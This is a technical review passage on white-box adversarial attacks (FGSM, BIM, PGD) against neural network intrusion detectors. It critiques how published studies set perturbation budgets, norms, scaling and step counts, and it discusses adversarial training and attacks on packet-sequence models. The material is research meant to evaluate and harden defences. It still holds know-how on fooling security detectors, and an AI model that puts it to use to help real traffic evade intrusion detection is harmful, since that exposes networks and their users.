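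Min-max scaling can use different ranges. In *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021) scaled ten features of the Bot-IoT dataset to between −1 and 1, so their ε of 0.1 is a twentieth of the range. In their untargeted FGSM test on a two-class detector, scores fell at ε = 0.2 and above. They compared this with an earlier study's attack, which had fooled an NSL-KDD detector at ε = 0.02, and concluded that Bot-IoT detectors are more robust.

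The two budgets aren't comparable, though. One-hot encoded NSL-KDD has 122 inputs, so by the rough $\sqrt{n}$ rule from the previous section, a detector with ten inputs needs an ε about 3.5 times larger. If the earlier study scaled its features to between 0 and 1, the wider scale doubles that factor. Together, these effects would account for a sevenfold difference out of the tenfold gap, even if the datasets didn't differ in robustness.

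### Categories and flags

A one-hot protocol field with columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP represents a TCP connection as (1, 0, 0). If the gradient's signs are minus, plus, plus, a step of 0.1 changes this to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which isn't a valid protocol. Clipping to between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because all three values are already in that range. Setting the largest column to 1 and the others to 0 makes the field valid again, but it restores TCP, which cancels the change. Switching from TCP to UDP changes two columns by 1 each, so a perturbation budget ε below 1 doesn't allow any other valid protocol. Yes-no flags have the same problem, because their only valid values are 0 and 1.

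The one-hot columns for protocol, service and connection status make up 84 of the 122 columns in an encoded NSL-KDD record. If all the weights are of similar size, more than two thirds of FGSM's effect on the logit, before any clipping, comes from these columns, where every small change is invalid.

Z-scoring the one-hot columns does not solve the problem. The column for a service that appears in 1% of records has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an ε of 0.1 moves the unscaled value by only 0.01, while a real switch to that service moves it by 1, or about ten standard deviations. With integer codes, a small step can instead replace one service with an unrelated one. If 70 services are numbered in sequence and scaled to between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 spans almost seven codes.

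### How far the steps reach

In BIM and PGD, $N$ steps of size $\alpha$ move a feature by at most $\alpha N$. If $\alpha N$ is less than $\epsilon$, an attack that starts at the original record never reaches the edge of the box, and its true budget is smaller than the stated one. Saha and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.01$ and ten steps for $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is only just enough to reach the edge. If the gradient's sign reverses for a single step, that feature ends 0.08 from its original value.

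A random start needs more steps, because a feature that begins at the edge opposite the attack direction has to cross the full width of the box, $2\varepsilon$. Suppose $\alpha N = \varepsilon$ and the gradient's signs never change. Only features that start at the original value or on the side the attack pushes toward will reach the edge. Averaged over random starts, a feature ends $0.75\varepsilon$ from its original value in the attack direction. On a linear detector, PGD would therefore move the logit on average only three quarters as far as FGSM does with the same $\varepsilon$. An experimenter could easily mistake this for evidence that FGSM is the stronger attack.

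Library defaults differ in how far they let each feature move. The torchattacks settings allow a total movement of 2.5ε, enough to cross the box. The CleverHans settings allow about 1.7ε, as do those in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.defenses.projected_adversarial_defense*, which sets ε to 0.3, α to 0.1 and the number of steps to five. A movement of 1.7ε is enough for BIM, but some features in a randomly started PGD run may not reach the far side of the box.

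Once the steps can cross the perturbation box, adding more steps helps only if the loss surface is curved. Increasing the step size α instead of the number of steps $N$ also reaches the edge, but larger steps are more likely to overshoot a benign region. A simple check is to double $N$ and see whether the result changes.

### What the norm allows

Under the max norm, an attacker can change every feature by the full ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the attacker can change one feature by ε, or all $n$ features by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ each. With 58 features and ε = 0.3, an even spread allows a change of 0.04 per feature. The 1-norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, allows only 0.005 per feature for the same even spread.

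At the same ε, the max norm always allows at least as much perturbation as the other two norms, so comparing attacks across norms at equal ε gives the max-norm attack a larger budget.

None of these norms measures an attacker's effort. The Euclidean norm adds squared changes in bytes to squared changes in seconds, weighted according to the scaling. In the outlier example, sending 2.8 million extra bytes uses as much of the budget as lengthening the connection by one standard deviation. The max norm doesn't add the changes together, but its limits on bytes and seconds still depend on the scaling.

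### What studies report

Two more studies show how much depends on step count and perturbation budget. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* (Awad, Zakaria and Hassan, 2025) attacks a flow-record detector trained on CIC-IDS2017, then tests defences for it. *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks* (Aloraini, Javed and Rana, 2024) attacks detectors that monitor messages between a car's electronic control units.

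| Study | Norm | ε | α | Steps | Random start | Scaling | Editable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debicha and colleagues | not reported | varied; value behind the headline results not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | z-score | no limit stated |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | max, implied by FGSM | 0 to 1 | none (FGSM) | 1 | none (FGSM) | min-max, −1 to 1 | all ten inputs |
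| Aloraini and colleagues | max, Euclidean and 1-norm | 1 to 10 | 0.1 | not reported | not reported | none mentioned for the baseline detector | eight data bytes |
| Awad and colleagues | max in one place, Euclidean in another | FGSM 0.2; BIM and PGD 0.3 | not reported | 100 | not reported | 0 to 1 | all 58 inputs |
| Saha and colleagues | not reported | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | not reported | logarithm, ranks, whitening | no limit stated |

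None of the four studies that ran PGD reports whether it used a random start. All except the study by Saha and colleagues used IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, where the `num_random_init` setting controls the number of random starts in PGD. A practical exercise from ApXML sets it to 1 by hand. When it is 0, PGD under the max norm is the same computation as BIM, so any difference in their scores must come from another setting or from the data.

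This may be why Debicha and colleagues report the same accuracy, 8.85%, for BIM and PGD. The scores would also match if the gradient's signs stayed the same throughout the box, because PGD would then reach the same corner from any starting point, given enough steps. Reporting the random-start setting would distinguish the two explanations.

### Different budgets in one comparison

Awad and colleagues' detector was 98.1% accurate on clean records, 54.5% under FGSM, 45% under BIM and 46% under PGD. Iteration may not explain the whole 9.5-point gap between FGSM and BIM, because BIM also had a larger budget, with an ε of 0.3 rather than 0.2. On a linear detector, that increase alone would raise FGSM's effect on the logit by half. Running FGSM at 0.3 would show how much of the gap remains. The one-point difference between BIM and PGD is too small to rank them. Awad and colleagues report drawing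 5,000 test records for each attack, so one point is 50 records, about the difference chance would produce between two separate samples.

The paper also lists the max norm for all three attacks in its attack settings but gives the Euclidean norm when describing how the examples were generated. If the budget is spread evenly across features, the average change per feature differs almost eightfold between the two norms.

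The choice of editable features also affects the result. To preserve the traffic's function, Awad and colleagues removed about twenty features from the data and let the attacks alter the remaining 58. This meant the detector could not use the removed features either. It might have caught more of the altered records if those features had stayed in the data and the attacks had been prevented from changing them.

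### Why FGSM appeared to beat PGD in a car

Cars commonly use the controller area network (CAN) protocol. Each CAN message, or frame, has an identifier, a length and up to eight data bytes. Aloraini and colleagues trained a small neural network as a surrogate on normal and denial-of-service frames. They used it to craft adversarial examples, which they tested on two other detectors: a baseline neural network with ten inputs, and MTH-IDS, a multi-stage system built largely from decision trees. The attacks could alter the data bytes but not the identifier or length.

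At ε = 1, they report success rates of about 47% for FGSM and BIM and lower rates for PGD. They suggest that FGSM and BIM make more noticeable changes through a "gradual and iterative process", but this can't explain the FGSM result because FGSM takes a single step. Their counts for the baseline detector point to a different explanation. On clean data, the detector missed none of the 587,521 denial-of-service frames and wrongly flagged 145,186 of the 988,871 normal ones.

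| Norm | ε | FGSM: missed attack frames | FGSM: false alarms | PGD: missed attack frames | PGD: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 1 | 587,521 | 147,180 | 0 | 145,186 |
| Euclidean | 1 | 587,521 | 146,565 | 587,521 | 146,563 |
| 1-norm | 1 | 0 | 145,570 | 0 | 145,571 |
| Max | 10 | 587,521 | 305,246 | 0 | 145,186 |
| Euclidean | 10 | 587,521 | 202,113 | 587,521 | 200,442 |
| 1-norm | 10 | 587,521 | 150,655 | 587,521 | 150,682 |

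With the Euclidean norm or the 1-norm, FGSM and PGD perform almost equally, differing by at most two frames at ε = 1. Euclidean PGD reaches the headline figure of 47% on this detector. PGD looks weaker mainly when its Euclidean and 1-norm versions are compared with max-norm FGSM, which has a larger budget at the same ε.

In the MTH-IDS results, too, most of the difference between norms disappears once the budgets are roughly matched. A 1-norm budget of 10 spread over eight bytes averages 1.25 per byte, close to a max-norm budget of 1. FGSM caused 387,975 false alarms with the 1-norm budget and 383,797 with the max-norm budget.

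Max-norm PGD is the exception. Its error counts are identical to those for clean data at both budgets and on both detectors. The norm can't explain this, because under BIM, with the same norm and step size, the baseline detector missed every denial-of-service frame and raised 147,193 false alarms at ε = 1. The Toolbox runs both attacks with the same code, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the PGD run that left the frames unaltered. A random start alone would be unlikely to leave every count unchanged.

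Step size doesn't explain the ranking either. All the attacks with a step size used 0.1, so they needed at least ten steps to reach ε = 1 and 100 to reach ε = 10. The paper doesn't give the iteration limit. BIM probably had enough steps, though, because it caused 303,465 false alarms on the baseline detector at ε = 10, almost as many as FGSM.

Scaling was the same for every attack on the baseline detector, so it can't explain their ranking, but it does affect what the results mean. The paper mentions no scaling for this detector, so ε = 1 is one unit of a byte that runs from 0 to 255. A Euclidean budget of 1 spread evenly over eight bytes changes each byte by about 0.35. Bytes in a real frame can only be whole numbers, so rounding would undo the change.

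The 47% also overstates the attack's effect because it includes 145,186 normal frames that the detector had already misclassified. FGSM caused new errors on 41% of the frames that the detector had classified correctly. Of these new errors, 587,521 were on denial-of-service frames and 1,994 were on other frames. The denial-of-service frames were misclassified either all together or not at all, which suggests that they were nearly identical and that their errors may amount to a single successful example.

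MTH-IDS caught every altered denial-of-service frame, because its trees detect them mainly by the identifier, which the attack could not edit. But under FGSM at ε = 10, its false alarms rose from 226,443 to 744,010, or three quarters of all normal frames. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell nine points, from 88% on the clean version of the same frames to 79%. The abstract reports a drop from 97%, but that figure comes from the detector's original evaluation.

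### Settings that make results comparable

The tutorial for secml-torch gives a complete basic configuration for PGD in a few lines: max norm, ε of 4/255, step size of 1/255, 20 steps and a random start. That is nearly enough for images, whose pixel scale everyone knows. A study of traffic needs to report more:

- The norm, ε, α, number of steps and number of random starts for every attack, including any values left at the library's defaults, along with the library's version.
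- The scaling formula and its fitted statistics for each feature, so that readers can convert ε into bytes, seconds or packets. A few worked conversions, including one for a feature with large outliers, would make an unreasonable budget obvious.
- The encoding of categories, the features the attack could edit, and the rules for clipping and rounding. If the experimenters removed features from the detector instead of freezing them, they should say so.
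- The loss, the label the attack moves away from or towards, and whether the attack returns its last point or its best one.
- The records attacked and the denominator of the success rate, with separate counts for missed attacks, false alarms and records already misclassified before the attack.

To rank FGSM, BIM and PGD, experimenters should give all three the same norm, ε, scaling and editable features, run them on the same records, and repeat the test at several values of ε.

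## White-box experiments on flow records

White-box experiments on flow records all follow much the same plan. Researchers train a neural network on a public dataset, use the network's gradient to alter the test records, and measure how many more mistakes it makes. They edit the records directly in a table, without sending any packets.

### The first studies

In 2017 Rigaki found that FGSM significantly reduced the accuracy of deep-learning intrusion detectors, as did the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the features with the most influence on the output. This is the earliest experiment on intrusion detectors listed in *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings*, by Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani. In 2018 Warzyński and Kołaczek used FGSM to generate adversarial examples from NSL-KDD, in what Mohammadian and colleagues call "a very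 simple experiment".

*Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries* (Wang, 2018) tested a wider range of attacks on the same dataset. Besides FGSM and JSMA, Wang ran DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. He confirmed that the detectors were vulnerable and examined how much each feature contributed to the adversarial examples.

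Experiments with the iterative attacks followed soon after. A table of earlier work in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* lists two studies from 2019: Peng and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on NSL-KDD, and Ibitoye and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on Bot-IoT.

### Accuracy below chance

Debicha and colleagues report one of the largest drops in accuracy. They used only NSL-KDD's training file, training on 80% of its records and testing on the other 20%. Their detector had two hidden layers of 512 units and classified records as "normal" or "anomaly". Its accuracy on the clean test records was 99.61%. They then ran untargeted attacks on the whole test set, raising ε step by step. Accuracy fell to 14.13% under FGSM and to 8.85% under both BIM and PGD.

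Random guessing would be about 50% accurate, and labelling every record normal would be 53.5% accurate. The adversarial attacks can push accuracy far below both figures because they move each record away from its correct label, so the detector labels attack records as normal and normal records as attacks. After the BIM attack, reversing all the detector's answers would give 91% accuracy.

The 91% error rate includes harmless traffic classified as malicious, which real attackers have no reason to cause, so it isn't an evasion rate. It does limit what the evasion rate could be. The test set has 13,468 normal records and 11,725 attacks, and an accuracy of 8.85% means about 22,960 errors. Even if every normal record became a false alarm, the remaining 9,500 or so errors must be missed attacks. BIM and PGD therefore hid at least 81% of the attacks and perhaps all of them. The same calculation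 for FGSM gives at least 70%.

These rates are very high, but they come from the strongest setting in the experiment, and the text doesn't give its ε. The paper's conclusion that the attacks defeat the detector "with sufficient distortion" is suitably conditional.

### When accuracy and recall disagree

Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that accuracy can remain high while a detector misses many attacks. Their Bot-IoT detector had ten inputs, four hidden layers and two outputs. Under a targeted FGSM attack with ε = 1, half of each feature's scaled range, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 92.7%, while recall fell to 56.3%. An organisation satisfied with any accuracy above 90% might not notice the missed attacks.

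The warning is sound, but these figures can't mean that 44% of the attacks evaded the detector. Only 107 of the 733,705 test records are benign, so accuracy on this set should match the share of attacks detected to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The likely cause is how the software calculated recall. Each of the two outputs gives its own score between 0 and 1, and the higher score decides the label. If the software counted a record only when the correct output passed 0.5, recall could be 56.3% even though the correct output scored higher 92.7% of the time. The reported precision of 89.5% also fits this explanation. If it is right, the attack hid about 7% of the malicious records.

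The untargeted version lowered accuracy further, to 76.8%, which implies that about 23% of the attacks evaded detection. The difference between the versions is odd because they should be equivalent for a two-label detector. The paper describes the targeted version as making records resemble "the classification feature", which may mean that it pushed them towards their own correct labels. That would explain why accuracy barely changed until ε reached 0.8.

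Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained a detector with five labels. Untargeted FGSM cut its accuracy from 95.6% to 14.1%, with most of the drop occurring by ε = 0.1. They point out that some of the mislabelled attacks would still raise an alarm, but for the wrong type of attack.

### Which features the attack needs

Mohammadian and colleagues asked which parts of a flow record matter most to an attacker. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on 76 features from CIC-IDS2017 and from CIC-DDoS2019, which is mostly denial-of-service traffic. To restrict FGSM to one group of features, they multiplied its step by a mask with a 1 for each feature in the group and a 0 for the rest. They attacked only records that the network had labelled correctly and counted any wrong label as a success, including the label for a different attack.

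With every feature available and ε = 0.01, FGSM changed the label of 38% of the CIC-IDS2017 records and 40% of the CIC-DDoS2019 records. The CIC-IDS2017 figure is misleading because four fifths of those records are benign. The rate for malicious records alone, calculated from the paper's counts, is 88%.

| Features altered at ε = 0.01 | Number | CIC-IDS2017, malicious | CIC-IDS2017, benign | CIC-DDoS2019, all |
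|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 88.5% | 26.1% | 39.8% |
| Forward, backward and whole-flow | 61 | 88.0% | 7.7% | 36.7% |
| Forward packets | 24 | 70.6% | 4.6% | 27.8% |
| Backward packets | 22 | 55.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Payload sizes | 16 | 53.1% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Timing | 27 | 50.3% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Whole-flow | 15 | 33.2% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Packet headers | 14 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Forward packets are those sent by the side that opened the connection, usually the attacker. Changing only their 24 features made the detector mislabel 71% of the malicious records in CIC-IDS2017. This is more worrying than the result for all 76 features, because an attacker has much less control over what the victim sends back.

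Perturbing header features, mostly TCP flags, had almost no effect. Mohammadian and colleagues suggest that the group is too small and that flags are weak indicators of the type of attack. Size can't be the main reason, since the whole-flow group has only one more feature and perturbing it succeeded thirty times as often on malicious records.

Changing more features didn't always make FGSM more effective. For one slow denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017, FGSM fooled the detector on 25% of records when it changed every feature, but on 70% when it left some unchanged, including the timing of the whole flow and the TCP flag counts. If the loss were linear, each extra feature could only strengthen the attack. The result suggests that the single step overshoots, and that FGSM at a fixed ε can badly underestimate what an attacker could do within the same perturbation limit.

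The success rate also rises sharply at certain budgets. FGSM fooled the detector on 0.1% of the SSH password-guessing records at ε = 0.001 and on all of them at ε = 0.01, so a study's conclusion about password guessing would depend on which value it tested. The paper doesn't mention scaling the features, so it's unclear what either value means in bytes or seconds.

### Deeper networks

In a draft from October 2025, elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether adding layers makes a detector easier to fool. They trained five networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a successor to CIC-IDS2017, and ran FGSM with ε from 0 to 0.1 standard deviations. On clean records, all five had a recall of at least 99.9%, so the extra layers brought no visible benefit. The table shows recall under attack. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes in the paper.

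| Hidden layers | Parameters | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,121 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 13,505 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 30,017 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 145,217 | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 153,409 | 0.915 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 |

At the largest budget, the one-layer network still caught 70% of the attacks, while the five-layer network caught none. The loss of recall in this experiment measures evasion in feature space, because false alarms have little effect on it. Since about 20% of the test records are attacks, the reported precision implies that the one-layer network's false alarms fell from about twelve per 10,000 flows to about six.

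The fall in false alarms is a little strange, because an attack that pushes every record away from its true label should leave existing false alarms in place and add new ones. It makes more sense if the attack used the network's own predictions as labels, which is the library default described earlier, and most benign records were too far from the decision boundary to cross it.

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a small number of inputs protects shallow detectors, and that each new layer adds complexity which an attacker can exploit. The trend in the table supports some effect of this kind, but it isn't clean evidence about depth. The layers also differ in width, from 64 to 512 units. The four-layer network has nearly five times as many parameters as the three-layer one and did slightly better at the two largest budgets. The fifth layer added only 6% more parameters, yet recall fell from 0.325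 to zero. Total size therefore doesn't explain the results either. The paper reports one network of each depth, so some of the differences may come from the random starting weights.

For comparison, they trained the same five designs on MNIST digits. Accuracy at ε = 0.1 ranged from 35% with one hidden layer to 50% with four, so depth helped slightly at most. But clean accuracy was only 87% to 91%, while networks like these usually exceed 97% on MNIST. Something probably went wrong in training, which makes the contrast between images and traffic less convincing than the traffic results.

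### One step against forty

Raj and colleagues published the cleanest comparison of single-step and iterative attacks in June 2026. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, with 30 standardised features and twelve labels. Both attacks used the max norm, the same three budgets and the same 246,283 test records. The iterative attack took 40 steps of ε/4, enough to cross the permitted box several times. They call this attack PGD, but it starts from the original record, so it is BIM as defined earlier.

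The two neural detectors are more similar than the names "CNN" and "LSTM" suggest. The "CNN" has six fully connected layers of 256 units and no convolutions, and the LSTM receives all 30 features at once, as a sequence of length one.

| | "CNN", FGSM | "CNN", BIM | LSTM, FGSM | LSTM, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 0.01** | 95.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% |
| **ε = 0.05** | 56.1% | 45.3% | 58.3% | 49.0% |
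| **ε = 0.10** | 49.5% | 28.7% | 51.3% | 29.6% |

Clean accuracy was 99.1% for the CNN and 99.4% for the LSTM. In every row, BIM lowered both networks' accuracy by 9 to 22 percentage points more than FGSM did. Both attacks had the same budget, so the larger drop must come from recomputing the gradient. At the largest budget, BIM left both detectors less accurate than labeling everything a port scan, which would be right 36% of the time.

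Raj and colleagues recommend CNN-based detectors for hostile environments. Their results support this only at ε = 0.01, since the LSTM scored higher at both larger values of ε. Neither network has convolutional layers, so the results are not evidence about convolutions.

In the paper's headline result, the accuracy of a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the label, fell from 99.98%, the best of any model on clean data, to 26.8% at ε = 0.01. Trees have no gradient, so the attack on the forest used examples made against the "CNN". The forest was probably labelling almost everything benign, although the paper says that it also failed to classify benign traffic correctly. Benign records make up 26.9% of the test set, and labelling everything benign would produce a weighted F1 score of 0.114, close to the reported 0.116.

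The features may partly explain such a sudden collapse. The detectors received each flow's identifier, coded as an integer, and its timestamp. In a staged capture, each type of attack tends to run in its own time slot, so a classifier can learn the schedule. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 moves a flow by 14 minutes, which might be enough to put it in a different slot. Some of the measured fragility could then come from a shortcut that wouldn't exist on a live network. Retraining without these two columns would show whether it does.

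The paper also reports that attack types differ widely in robustness, with F1 scores falling by up to 78% for reconnaissance and by 0.04% for password guessing. This ranking doesn't hold on CIC-IDS2017, where Mohammadian and colleagues fooled their detector on every password-guessing record at ε = 0.01. Raj and colleagues support their ranking with what they call CLEVER scores. The real CLEVER method estimates how far an input must move before a given network's classification of it changes. Their formula averages the distances between records of the same class and doesn't involve the network, so it measures how spread out a class is.

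### Why PGD can look weaker than FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarev found the opposite ranking in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026). Their neural detector for UNSW-NB15 had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and took standardised features as input. They measured its robustness as average accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.30, which was 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD, so PGD appeared to be the weaker attack.

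The next experiment varied the step size α with the number of steps fixed at ten. The middle column of the table below gives the maximum distance ten steps can move a feature before projection.

| Attack | Furthest reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
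| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beats FGSM once its steps can cover the largest budget, ε = 0.30. In the original setting, ten steps of α = 0.01 cover only 0.10, so every PGD attack with a larger nominal budget was really an attack at 0.10.

Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently. They say that projection cancels the progress of small steps when ε is small, and that ten steps of 0.01 use the full budget at ε = 0.30. The second claim is an arithmetic slip, since ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10. The first is also wrong when the signs of the gradient stay the same, because at ε = 0.033 the fourth step reaches the edge of the box and projection keeps the record there. They describe the effect as specific to standardised tabular data, but steps that are too short would weaken PGD on any data.

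Their proposed remedy, setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, would fix most of the problem. However, if the gradient for a feature changes sign along the way, the total change to that feature will fall short of ε. A larger step seems safer, since the two largest values of α in the table gave the strongest attacks.

The paper mainly aimed to compare gradient attacks with attacks that only query the model. Square Attack, one of the latter, tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. On UNSW-NB15 it reduced the average accuracy of a random forest from 0.964 to 0.184, and that of XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, from 0.974 to 0.299. ZOO, which estimates gradients from small differences in the output, left XGBoost at 0.886. This result overstates XGBoost's robustness, because the output is flat inside each leaf of a decision tree, so ZOO's estimated gradient is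 often zero and gives the attack no direction to follow.

These results don't show whether gradient-free attacks are stronger than FGSM or PGD on a neural detector, because Rajhans and Khawarev ran the gradient attacks only on the neural network and the gradient-free attacks only on the trees. They reasoned that exact gradients make white-box attacks strictly stronger, but this isn't always true because a network's gradient can vanish too. The neural detector is also a weak baseline, with a clean accuracy of 77.4%, about twenty points below that of the trees on the same data.

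### Training on adversarial examples

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. A 2019 study trained a UNSW-NB15 detector this way, and *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* later extended that study. A year after the extension, Debicha and colleagues mistakenly described their own study as the first, to the best of their knowledge, to test adversarial training for intrusion detection.

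The 2020 study was broader than the later one by Debicha and colleagues. It reduced UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD to five features each and used a feed-forward, a convolutional and a recurrent network for each dataset. All six detectors were 96% or 97% accurate on clean records. The study then attacked them with FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

FGSM was the least damaging attack on NSL-KDD. BIM and PGD usually had similar effects, and on UNSW-NB15 they cut the accuracy of the convolutional and recurrent detectors by about half. The largest drops were in the recurrent detectors, whose accuracy fell by almost 85% under DeepFool on UNSW-NB15 and by 90% under Carlini-Wagner on NSL-KDD. A detector that resists FGSM, BIM and PGD may therefore be vulnerable to other attacks.

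As a defence, the study retrained each of the six detectors against each of the five attacks, producing thirty models. It generated adversarial examples for each batch during training, following the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues. The abstract reports better robustness against all five attacks. But the study tested each retrained model only against the attack used in its training, so the results can't show whether training against PGD, for instance, also protects against Carlini-Wagner.

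Debicha and colleagues made adversarial examples with PGD and mixed them into the training data at shares of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, repeating this for several values of the training ε. They then attacked each retrained detector with PGD at increasing strength.

Training with a larger ε forced the attacker to make bigger changes, but a strong enough attack still reduced accuracy considerably. The share of adversarial data mattered much less. Higher shares improved robustness when the training ε was 0.7, but not at the other values. Debicha and colleagues suggest that once the network has seen enough adversarial examples, more of the same kind add little information. This is plausible but doesn't explain why 0.7 was an exception. Accuracy on clean records fell slightly.

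Rajhans and Khawarev used much milder adversarial training, in which 20% of the examples were adversarial, generated with FGSM at ε = 0.05. It raised average accuracy under attack by roughly 0.08 to 0.12 across UNSW-NB15 and a dataset of phishing addresses, with somewhat smaller gains on UNSW-NB15. Clean accuracy fell by 2% to 4%. That is a serious drawback on a busy network, where a two-point loss made up entirely of false alarms would add 200 of them for every 10,000 flows.

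Results for retrained networks all depend on whether the experimenters attacked the network again after retraining it. A retrained network can learn to handle examples made using the old network's gradient and still be just as easy to fool with new examples.

The three-feature detector from earlier shows how this happens. FGSM with ε = 0.2 changed its malicious record from (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). Suppose retraining produces a detector with the logit $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 0.9$. The stored adversarial record now has a logit of 0.2 and raises an alarm, so the defence seems to work. But a fresh FGSM attack on the retrained detector, again with ε = 0.2, lowers all three features of the original record to give (0.4, 0.1, 0.2). This record has a logit of −0.2, so the detector classifies it as benign.

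Debicha and colleagues probably ran PGD again on each retrained detector. They write that they applied the attack after training, and the steep losses at high ε are what a fresh attack would produce. The 2020 study is less clear, because its "new adversarial samples", which the models hadn't seen in training, could still have come from the old network's gradient. Rajhans and Khawarev don't say which network they used to generate the test examples for their hardened detector.

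Their training with FGSM raises a further doubt, because the image networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on large-budget FGSM examples had no defence against PGD. A convincing test of the hardened detector would use PGD, with steps long enough to cover the budget, and at least one attack that doesn't rely on gradients.

### Sensitive inputs and possible traffic

White-box experiments are good evidence that these detectors are sensitive to small, coordinated changes in their inputs. Different research groups have found this across datasets and network designs, and the drops in performance are too large for flaws in individual papers to explain. The experiments don't show whether any computer could send traffic that produces the altered records.

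The researchers themselves are unsure whether the altered flow records could correspond to real traffic. Raj and colleagues first write that an attacker "could plausibly implement" changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations, but in their limitations they write that all FGSM and PGD attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". Rajhans and Khawarev note that their attacks ignored the constraint that packet counts place on byte counts. Mohammadian and colleagues point out that a person can confirm by looking that an altered image still shows the same thing, but that nobody can do this for a flow record.

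Even the forward-only attack, which comes closest to what an attacker controls, changed each feature independently, so FGSM can raise the minimum packet length and lower the maximum in the same step. If all the packets in a flow have the same length, the minimum then exceeds the maximum.

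## White-box experiments on packet sequences

A detector that reads packets one by one receives individual packet lengths rather than their minimum, maximum and mean, so an attack can't give it inconsistent statistics, such as a minimum above the maximum. But packet sequences complicate an attack in other ways. Flows differ in length, many of the packets come from the other side of the connection, and changing one packet affects how the detector processes every packet after it.

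### How the gradient reaches each packet

In a recurrent network, each step's state feeds into the next, and backpropagation can't run around this loop. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) therefore unfolds the network into one copy per time step, with each copy passing its state to the next. The result is an ordinary deep network, so backpropagation can run from the output to the first packet. This procedure, backpropagation through time, gives one gradient entry per feature per packet. A flow of 20 packets with 15 features each has 300 entries, which FGSM, BIM and PGD can use just like the entries for a flow record.

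A tiny example detector takes only the scaled length $x_t$ of each packet as input. Its state starts at zero and follows $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} - x_t)$, and a positive state means "attack". A malicious flow has three packets, each slightly shorter than average, with a scaled length of −0.2.

| | State after packet 1 | State after packet 2 | State after packet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original flow** | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
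| **Packet 1 lengthened by 0.3** | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Packets 2 and 3 lengthened by 0.3** | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Lengthening the first packet turns all three states negative, so the detector never raises an alarm. Lengthening both of the others by the same amount doesn't change any of its decisions. The chain rule explains the difference:

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial h_3}{\partial h_2}\cdot\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x_1} \approx 0.15 \times 1.69 \times (-0.96) \approx -0.24$$

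The corresponding figures for packets 2 and 3 are −0.08 and −0.05. The recurrent weight of 3 amplifies early evidence, and the tanh function flattens near 1, so later packets hardly move a state that is already close to 1. If the recurrent weight were 0.5, the influence of early packets would fade and the last packet would matter most. The packets most vulnerable to attack therefore depend on the network's learned weights.

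If the detector can raise an alarm at any packet, the attacker's loss has to cover every output. Making only the last output negative would be useless, because the detector would already have raised an alarm at packet 1.

The gradient for packet 1 also depends on the packets that follow, including the server's replies. An experimenter has the whole recording, but a real attacker has to send packet 1 before the server replies. White-box tests on recorded flows therefore assume the attacker can predict the rest of the conversation.

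Papernot and colleagues note that FGSM works on recurrent networks as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Their experiment used film reviews, and because words aren't continuous, they used the gradient's signs to choose replacement words. They made an LSTM misclassify all 2,000 reviews in its training set by replacing, on average, about 9 of the 71 words in a review. Packets have both continuous and non-continuous features, since lengths and delays can change gradually but flags can't.

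### Budgets for flows of different lengths

The max norm limits each value separately, so the total change it allows grows with the length of the flow. If ε allows 10 milliseconds of extra delay per packet and the attacker sends every packet, a flow of ten packets can take at most 0.1 seconds longer, and a flow of a thousand at most 10 seconds longer. The 1-norm adds up all the changes, so a fixed limit leaves less for each packet as the flow gets longer.

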